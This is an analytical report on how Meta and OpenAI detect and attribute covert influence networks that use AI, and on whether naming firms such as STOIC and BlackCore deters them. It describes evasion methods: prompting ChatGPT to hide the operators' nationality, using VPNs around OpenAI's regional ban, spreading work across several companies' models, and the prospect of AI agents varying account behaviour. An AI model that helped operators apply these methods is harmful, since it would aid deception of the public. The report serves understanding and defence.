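OpenAI's information has led Meta to at least two networks, the Burke Institute and the Ghanaian network. The Ghanaian network's operators invented a youth movement called Empowering Ghana and supported former vice president Bawumia. Meta removed that network before Ghana's December 2024 election.

OpenAI also removed a Russian-run network from its own services after a lead from Meta. In late 2025 Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that the network's operators had disguised as local news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The operators had used AI for profile photos, ads and other material.

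OpenAI and Meta each saw a different part of the Burke operation. OpenAI could see that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their nationality. It could also see that they used virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, to get around the company's ban on access from Russia. Meta could see which accounts worked together, who followed them, and that the operators had paid for ads in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. It could not see the prompts or the account records on Substack, Telegram, X and LinkedIn, where many of the resulting comments appeared.

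A developer sees even less when operators divide the work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation whose operators used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. A single request for a comment about national sovereignty looks harmless, and a developer that sees nothing else may have no reason to investigate. Meta therefore thinks harmful activity can be easier to spot on the platforms where the material ends up.

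An AI developer may learn how an operation works internally. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank. It also discusses both groups' internal reporting, which a social media company would not normally see.

The two companies, even together, cannot shut down an operation that has its own website. After OpenAI banned the Burke Institute's accounts, Fortune (2026) reported that the institute's site was still online.

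### Has AI weakened detection?

Meta has said since May 2024 that AI has not substantially helped operators evade detection. In December 2025 it wrote that AI had not brought a "step change" in their ability to do so, and in August 2026 it repeated that behavioural detection methods "remain effective".

Meta argues that behavioural signals do not depend on what accounts post. For example, its system for finding fake accounts looks for rapid friend requests and coordinated actions between accounts.

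In March 2026, Meta described an Iranian network whose main personas included an American political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian cartoonist. Such personas had detailed backstories and several high-quality AI photos. Meta's automated systems still detected the network early. When the operators tried to return, they focused on speed and volume, and the new accounts did little except comment.

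But the reports cover only the networks Meta detected, so Meta could publish the same reassuring sentence whether it was catching nearly every network or only half. Outsiders could provide better evidence by running harmless fake networks, some with AI and some without, and counting how many Meta found. None of these reports includes such a test.

The tips also suggest that Meta relies on others to detect operations more than it implies. In August 2026 it wrote that it had identified that period's networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Yet its entry on the Burke Institute, its main example of synthetic personas, credits information from OpenAI, and the Pakistani and Ghanaian investigations also began with outside information. Meta presumably used behavioural signals to find the rest of the accounts in each case, but somebody else had noticed the operation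 first. Three cases are too few to show that AI helped the operators hide, and the Burke network was so small that Meta could reasonably have missed it.

How long a network survives also matters. The last Iranian entry in the August 2026 edition describes four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. They ran political meme accounts, used AI for some of their content and tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping to collaborate with them. About 79,400 accounts followed the Instagram accounts, apparently including some that did so before Meta's own investigators found the network.

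Readers cannot tell from the entry how many of those followers were real Americans. About 880,000 accounts followed the Ghanaian network on Instagram, and Meta found that the vast majority were outside Ghana, which suggested that the operators had bought fake engagement. Meta has better data than follower counts, and it reported "negligible engagement" from authentic communities for the Iranian network with the political scientist, which had about 41,000 Instagram followers. It gave no such assessment for the network with 79,400 followers.

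Even good engagement figures would not show whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Meta's claim concerns only its ability to find the networks.

In August 2026 Meta warned that the period in which defenders are ahead is "likely not indefinite". It was especially concerned about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of tasks and adjust to the results, though it had not yet seen operators use them extensively at scale. Most of the AI described so far produces content, and detection based on account behaviour largely does not depend on content. An agent could also decide when each account logs in, whom it befriends and how long it waits before replying, and could vary these habits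 from one account to the next. Meta wrote that such behavioural signals are difficult to mask "entirely, even with AI".

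## How Meta names firms that run influence operations, including STOIC

When Meta removes a network, the operators can open new accounts. If they work for a company, Meta can also ban the company, so that any account its staff open for the business breaks the rules, whatever they post. It can send a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that may come before a lawsuit, or it can go to court. These measures pose little threat to a foreign army, but a company may also lose customers if its name becomes public.

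In May 2019, Facebook banned and sent a letter to Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm whose fake accounts and Pages had mainly targeted African countries.

Hiring a firm also makes the sponsor harder to find. The client can agree on the campaign in a meeting and pay by bank transfer, and neither step leaves a trace on Facebook. The accounts lead back to the firm's staff, and the client can deny knowing them. In an interview with Pédech (2026) in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, deputy head of the French agency Viginum, described a disinformation economy in which more and more private companies and intermediaries sell influence services.

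### The STOIC network

In May 2024 Franklin and colleagues reported that Meta had removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts, which people in Israel had used to target mainly the United States and Canada. The operators posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens. They called for the release of hostages held by Hamas, praised Israel's military and criticised antisemitism on campuses. In posts aimed at Canadians, they claimed that radical Islam threatened liberal values.

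The accounts Meta linked to STOIC worked mostly in the comment sections of news organisations and public figures, including US lawmakers, where they left links to their own websites. Meta thought AI had probably written some of the comments, many of which had nothing to do with the post above them. Other users often replied that they were propaganda.

Meta's automated systems had been disabling many of the accounts before investigators looked at them. The operators kept adding more, probably from account farms, which create accounts in bulk for sale. The operators also seem to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Even so, only about 500 accounts followed the Pages, about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts, and fewer than 100 joined the Group.

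In February 2024, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published research on suspicious X accounts that were spreading allegations against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Meta followed this lead and found matching activity on its own platforms. DFRLab published a second study in March, on the campaign's Canadian side, and Meta confirmed that the activity in both studies belonged to one operation.

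The operators had routed their traffic through proxy servers in North America, but Meta found "links to STOIC", which it described as a political marketing and business intelligence firm in Tel Aviv. Franklin and colleagues did not say what the links were. Meta banned the firm and sent it a letter demanding that it immediately stop breaking Meta's rules.

OpenAI named the same firm that week. *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024), a story by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public, reports that OpenAI found STOIC had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, which fake accounts then posted. OpenAI also found that the firm had invented people and given them biographies. These findings make the link to STOIC much more convincing than Meta's one sentence alone.

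STOIC did not reply to NPR or *The New York Times*. It had advertised its AI-backed campaigns on LinkedIn but deleted those posts before the *Times*'s story appeared.

### Who paid for it

Meta did not name STOIC's client, but the *Times* did about a week later, in a story the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024). Four Israeli officials told the *Times* that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles relations with Jews abroad, had commissioned the campaign. According to the officials and documents about the operation, the ministry set aside about $2 million and hired STOIC to carry it out.

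The *Times* traced the campaign to October 2023, the month the war began. Israeli tech start-ups received emails and WhatsApp messages, some from government officials, inviting them to urgent meetings to become "digital soldiers". Members of several ministries attended the first meeting, in Tel Aviv. One official said the government may have hired other companies for further campaigns.

FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, had identified the campaign in March. It found that the fake accounts focused on more than a dozen members of Congress, many of them Black Democrats, and urged them to keep funding Israel's military. When Representative Ritchie Torres posted about fire safety, one account replied with a comment about Hamas.

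FakeReporter's new report, published the same day as the *Times*'s story, tied five websites to STOIC. They shared an internet address, which suggests a common owner but is weak evidence on its own, since hosting companies often put unrelated sites on one address. The source code was stronger evidence because it contained the word "stoico", part of the firm's web address, and referred to a GitHub user whose name resembled that of a STOIC co-founder. The user's profile later became inaccessible.

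This evidence connects the websites to the firm but not to the ministry. Only the *Times* had sources inside the ministry, documents and recordings of the meetings, which Meta would not normally have. Meta's own records might show where the operators logged in and how they paid for any ads, but they would not include a contract between a ministry and a marketing firm. Meta may still have suspected the ministry, but under its 2018 rules a campaign's praise for Israel would not have been enough to name the ministry.

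The ministry denied any involvement and said it had no connection to STOIC. It called the *Times*'s claims "baseless", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers*. The minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers, Michigan Public reported. The *Times* didn't name its sources, so readers have to trust the newspaper, but four officials and supporting documents are considerably stronger evidence than a general denial. *Haaretz* had also already reported in January that the Israeli government had bought technology for online influence campaigns.

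### A larger network with no company name

In August 2026 Meta reported another commercial operation in Israel, probably working for several clients. It had a much larger following than the STOIC network, but Meta published less about who ran it.

| | STOIC network, May 2024 | Israeli network, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts removed | 510 | 215 |
| Instagram accounts removed | 32 | 1,044 |
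| Pages and Groups removed | 11 Pages, one Group | 4 Pages |
| Page followers | About 500 | About 32,500 |
| Instagram followers | About 2,000 | About 248,000 |
| Comments | Some probably AI-written, many off the subject | AI-written to suit each post |
| Who Meta linked to it | STOIC | "individuals based in Israel" |
| Reported action besides removal | Ban and cease-and-desist letter | None |

Some of the 248,000 Instagram followers may not have been real people, because the operators ran clusters of automated accounts to make their main accounts look popular. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Meta did not say how it learned the name.

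The operators adapted the content to each country. They posted anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim material in France, the United Kingdom and Australia, partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and attacks on the governments of Iran and Angola. They created brands to criticise candidates before France's municipal elections in March 2026, and used a small cluster of bots to target New York's mayoral race.

French officials and the press had been naming an Israeli firm, BlackCore, as a suspect for months before Meta published. Reuters reported in May that French authorities suspected the firm of smearing three mayoral candidates from the left-wing party La France Insoumise (LFI). On 11 June Viginum's chief, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said at a press conference that technical work had led his agency to BlackCore. He said someone had used the same methods in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York, according to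 Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026).

Viginum published its evidence that day. It had found four websites, all registered in February 2026, that attacked LFI and its candidates in Marseille, Toulouse and Roubaix, partly with false or misleading accusations of crimes. One site had Hebrew characters in its image file names, and a TikTok account that promoted the campaign appeared to be located in Israel.

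Tracing the link from there to BlackCore took more steps. One of the firm's web addresses sat on the same server as two domains that led to tools for managing fake accounts and finding Facebook groups. One of these domains shared a mail server with the website of a supposed Palestinian charity, and only three domains used that server. On X, automated accounts commented on the charity's posts in the same way as those that commented on the Facebook Pages attacking the LFI candidates. BlackCore's own demonstration page advertised 1,600 fake personas on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

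Together, this is decent evidence, but each step depends on the one before it. Viginum thought an Israeli company was probably behind the campaign, but could not establish with enough confidence which company it was or exactly what it had done. BlackCore did not seem to be in Israel's company register, and its infrastructure overlapped with that of several other Israeli technology firms. Dhiver told Pédech only that the campaign might share features with BlackCore's activity, which is noticeably more cautious than what Brillant said at the press conference.

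The networks Meta and Viginum described may well be the same. Both involved attacks on candidates in the French municipal elections, and both extended to New York, Togo and Angola. But Viginum found fake accounts promoting the Angolan government and suspected they were connected to BlackCore, while Meta described anti-government messages there. A firm with several clients could conceivably have worked for both sides, or Meta and Viginum may have seen different networks.

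Meta did not mention BlackCore or explain why it named no firm. It may not have had the high confidence its rules require, and it would be hard to ban or send a legal letter to a company that may not legally exist. Naming the wrong firm could also harm an innocent business and lead to a lawsuit. These are reasonable grounds for caution, and Meta could have given them in a sentence. Because it didn't, readers have to guess whether Meta had ruled BlackCore out, was still investigating or had decided not to publish what it knew.

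In the same edition, Meta named Bindecy, an Israeli company, as the operator of a spyware tool for mobile phones, so a general reluctance to name Israeli companies doesn't explain the omission.

Nobody has publicly established who paid for the French campaign. Dhiver said Viginum could not trace a client using publicly available information. France has asked Israel for help, according to TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections*. More is known about Angola. In September 2026, The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* described a BlackCore programme that trained Angolan government employees and included launching a supervised influence operation.

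### Does naming a firm stop it?

BlackCore took down its website and LinkedIn page after the press named it in May. Viginum noted that the websites of a software company with technical links to BlackCore, which the press had not mentioned, were still online in June. Publicity evidently prompted BlackCore to remove its pages, but deleting a website is easy, and a firm can sell the same service under another name.

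In December 2022 Meta attributed the Doppelganger operation to two Russian companies, one of them the Social Design Agency (SDA), an IT and public relations firm. The EU sanctioned both companies in 2023, and the US Treasury did so in 2024. The US Department of Justice also linked them to Doppelganger's early infrastructure. In May 2024 Franklin and colleagues quoted the Treasury's statement that the campaign ran "at the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration". Meta therefore named the companies itself but relied publicly on the US government for the claim that the Kremlin directs Doppelganger.

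SDA continued its operations, and in the August 2026 edition of its threat report Meta reported removing several clusters of accounts linked to the firm. One cluster had 10 Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts, and was aimed at the EU and Ukraine. The operators promoted invented news brands, such as "Pulse Media UA", and posted about war fatigue and the cost of living.

Franklin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be unrealistic to expect such a campaign to end because one platform removed it or one government imposed sanctions, since its operators are paid to continue for as long as the client wants. Meta argues that exposing and removing these campaigns raises the operators' costs and makes their work worse.

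Franklin and colleagues reported that Doppelganger's operators started with fairly convincing copies of news sites, at web addresses that differed slightly from the real ones. After Meta blocked those addresses, the operators sent people through intermediate links full of random characters, which looked more suspicious. By April 2024 they had stopped posting links on Meta's platforms. They had also begun to break up words in their ads to get past Meta's filters, such as "U. kr. ai. n. e", which made some ads almost unreadable.

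Blocking led to all of these changes, none of which required Meta to name SDA, and the operators kept using the abandoned tactics on other services. Low engagement also doesn't show that naming worked. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank cited by Franklin and colleagues, found little or no genuine interaction with most of the Doppelganger posts it studied, but it published that finding in September 2022, before Meta had named either company.

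Some of the gains also did not last. Meta concluded in its August 2026 report that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." The SDA cluster described in that report was again using ads to send people to outside websites. The ads relied on chains of redirects and on geofencing, which shows a page only to visitors in chosen places. Meta had reported both techniques in 2023 and 2024. The main Doppelganger campaign stopped in late January 2026, for reasons Meta did not give, and returned in March with ads aimed at Hungary's election.

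The case of Ruposters, the Moscow news aggregator that has done government-related work, counts more against Meta's argument, because public exposure did not stop the firm or prevent it from finding an audience. Meta reported on it in August 2024. According to the March 2026 edition, Meta then found another Ruposters operation, which had begun in early 2025, months after the first report. It had 52 Facebook accounts, 134 Pages and 35 Instagram accounts, and had spent about $49,000 on ads. About 238,000 accounts followed the Pages. The operators made short videos and impersonated bodies such as the UN. Meta said they had "significant organic reach", meaning that many people saw the posts without paid promotion.

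Publicity could even help a firm. Franklin and colleagues warned that operators may use their notoriety to appear more influential than they are and justify their budgets to clients. Meta tries to counter this by reporting how few people followed or responded to a network. Unfortunately, it gave no assessment of genuine engagement for the Israeli network with 248,000 Instagram followers.

The effect of naming a firm is hard to isolate because Meta removes accounts at the same time, and sanctions may follow. Meta's reports are also skewed toward firms that reappear, since a company that quietly gave up this business after seeing what happened to STOIC would not appear in any report.

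A court order is a stronger measure than a ban, but it may not be enough either. Meta obtained a permanent injunction barring NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, from targeting users of its messaging service WhatsApp. In June 2026, Meta said it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links and was asking a US federal court to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

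In March 2026 Meta argued that governments can impose much heavier penalties than it can, because they can investigate and prosecute. That is right in principle, but there is less hope of government action when the client is a government, as the *Times* reported STOIC's was. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, called for an Israeli investigation after that story. FakeReporter's chief executive, Achiya Schatz, told NPR that his group's earlier reports on Israeli influence campaigns had made little difference.
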